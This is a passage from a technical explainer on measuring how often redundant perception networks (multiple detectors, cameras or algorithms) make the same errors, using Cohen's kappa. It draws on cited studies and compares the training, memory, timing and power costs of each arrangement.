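$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

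of the inputs. With $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 if the errors coincide as often as chance predicts, 1 if the networks err on exactly the same inputs, and negative if they share fewer errors than expected.

For example, suppose two classifiers each get 90 of 100 images right, and six of each classifier's ten errors are on the same images. Both are right on 86 images and both are wrong on six, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, which gives $\kappa = 0.10/0.18 \approx 0.56$. If the errors were independent, the classifiers would share about one error.

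Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. If both classifiers are wrong but give different labels, kappa counts this as a shared error, although a monitor that compares the labels would raise an alarm.

For two channels with the same error rate $e$, the share of one channel's errors that the other gets right is

$$(1-\kappa)(1-e)$$

This formula applies both to two networks and to one network on two views. In the earlier example of two networks that each err on 5% of views, kappa is 0 for the network whose errors are spread evenly over scenes and about 0.79 for the one whose errors are concentrated in a few. The formula then gives detection rates of 95% and 20%, as before. An engineer can use the same measure to compare adding a second view with adding a second network.

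For whole images in Nagao and Machida's test, kappa works out at about 0.87 for one detector on two cameras and 0.73 for two detectors on one camera. After allowing for chance, the two detectors' errors coincided less than one detector's errors on two cameras, but they were far from independent. If they had been independent, both detectors would have been wrong on 12% of the images, but both were wrong on 29%. Part of the excess probably comes from crowded scenes, in which any detector is likely to make at least one error.

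Errors on handwritten digits show the same dependence without this complication, because each image contains only one object. The best of Machida's three algorithms misclassified 109 of 10,000 digits. Even if the other two had each misclassified 10%, all three would have misclassified only about one of the same digits if their errors were independent. They all misclassified 66, because some digits are so badly written that very different algorithms fail on them.

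Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, examined which models fail together when they are trained on the same data. They worry that if several hospitals or car makers build models from similar data, those models could all fail at once.

Li and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 500. Two convolutional networks with different numbers of layers had strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Correlations were more widespread among large language models trained to classify financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar architectures. They deliberately used models not tuned for high accuracy in these experiments, so the correlations may differ for carefully trained perception networks.

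Li and colleagues also trained new last layers on existing image networks for four different datasets. Error rates on the four datasets rose and fell together as the underlying network changed. VGG networks, for instance, led to fewer errors than two ResNets on every dataset. This shows that the shared network affects performance across tasks, but it doesn't show that two models built on the same network fail on the same images.

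Buying a second perception system from another supplier doesn't guarantee different errors, because both suppliers may have started from the same public network or trained on the same images. To find out, the engineer has to run both systems on labelled scenes and count the errors they share, as Knight and Leveson did for separately written programs.

### What each arrangement costs

The arrangements differ more in how much training and memory they need than in running time. In the table, $K$ is the number of altered copies and $M$ is the number of networks or last layers.

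| Arrangement | Networks to train | Networks in memory | Runs per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One network, original and altered copies | 1 | 1 | $K+1$ |
| One network, two cameras | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One network with several last layers | 1, plus $M$ small layers | 1, plus $M$ small layers | slightly more than 1 |
| Several networks, one image | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
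| Several networks, each with its own image | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |

Two networks need two runs whether they receive the same image or different ones, so giving the second network an altered copy adds variety with little extra computation beyond altering the image. It also adds a source of false alarms, since the second network may fail on the copy even if it would have succeeded on the original.

The second network can be smaller than the first. Li and colleagues list 25.6 million parameters for ResNet-50 and 3.4 million for MobileNetV2, so adding MobileNetV2 to ResNet-50 would increase the stored parameters by about 13%. But if the smaller network is less accurate, it will cause more false alarms.

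Wakigami and colleagues measured the overhead of a second input on small single-board computers. One run of their digit network took about 36 milliseconds, and inputs arrived every 100 milliseconds. They tried processing both inputs in turn on one computer and running a copy of the same network on each of two computers.

When inputs arrived at regular intervals, the single computer had time for both runs and completed the comparison for 99.96% of the pairs. With random arrivals, it completed only 66%, because it dropped inputs while waiting for the other input in the pair. A car's cameras normally record at regular intervals, so the 99.96% figure is more relevant to them.

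The second computer made the check only slightly faster. The average response, measured from the arrival of the later input, took 48 milliseconds with two computers and 52 with one. The whole system used 12.0 watts with two computers running the network and 9.0 with one. Larger networks could benefit more from parallel hardware, since their runs take up more of the available time.

Machida recommends testing altered inputs before building additional models, because the alteration costs little and an engineer can add it to a system already in use. The engineer can then use the same labelled images to check whether a second network would catch enough of the remaining errors to justify its cost. In Nagao and Machida's whole-image count, replacing the second camera with a second detector would not have been worthwhile for a two-channel monitor, because the detector corrected no more images and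 disagreed with many more correct outputs.
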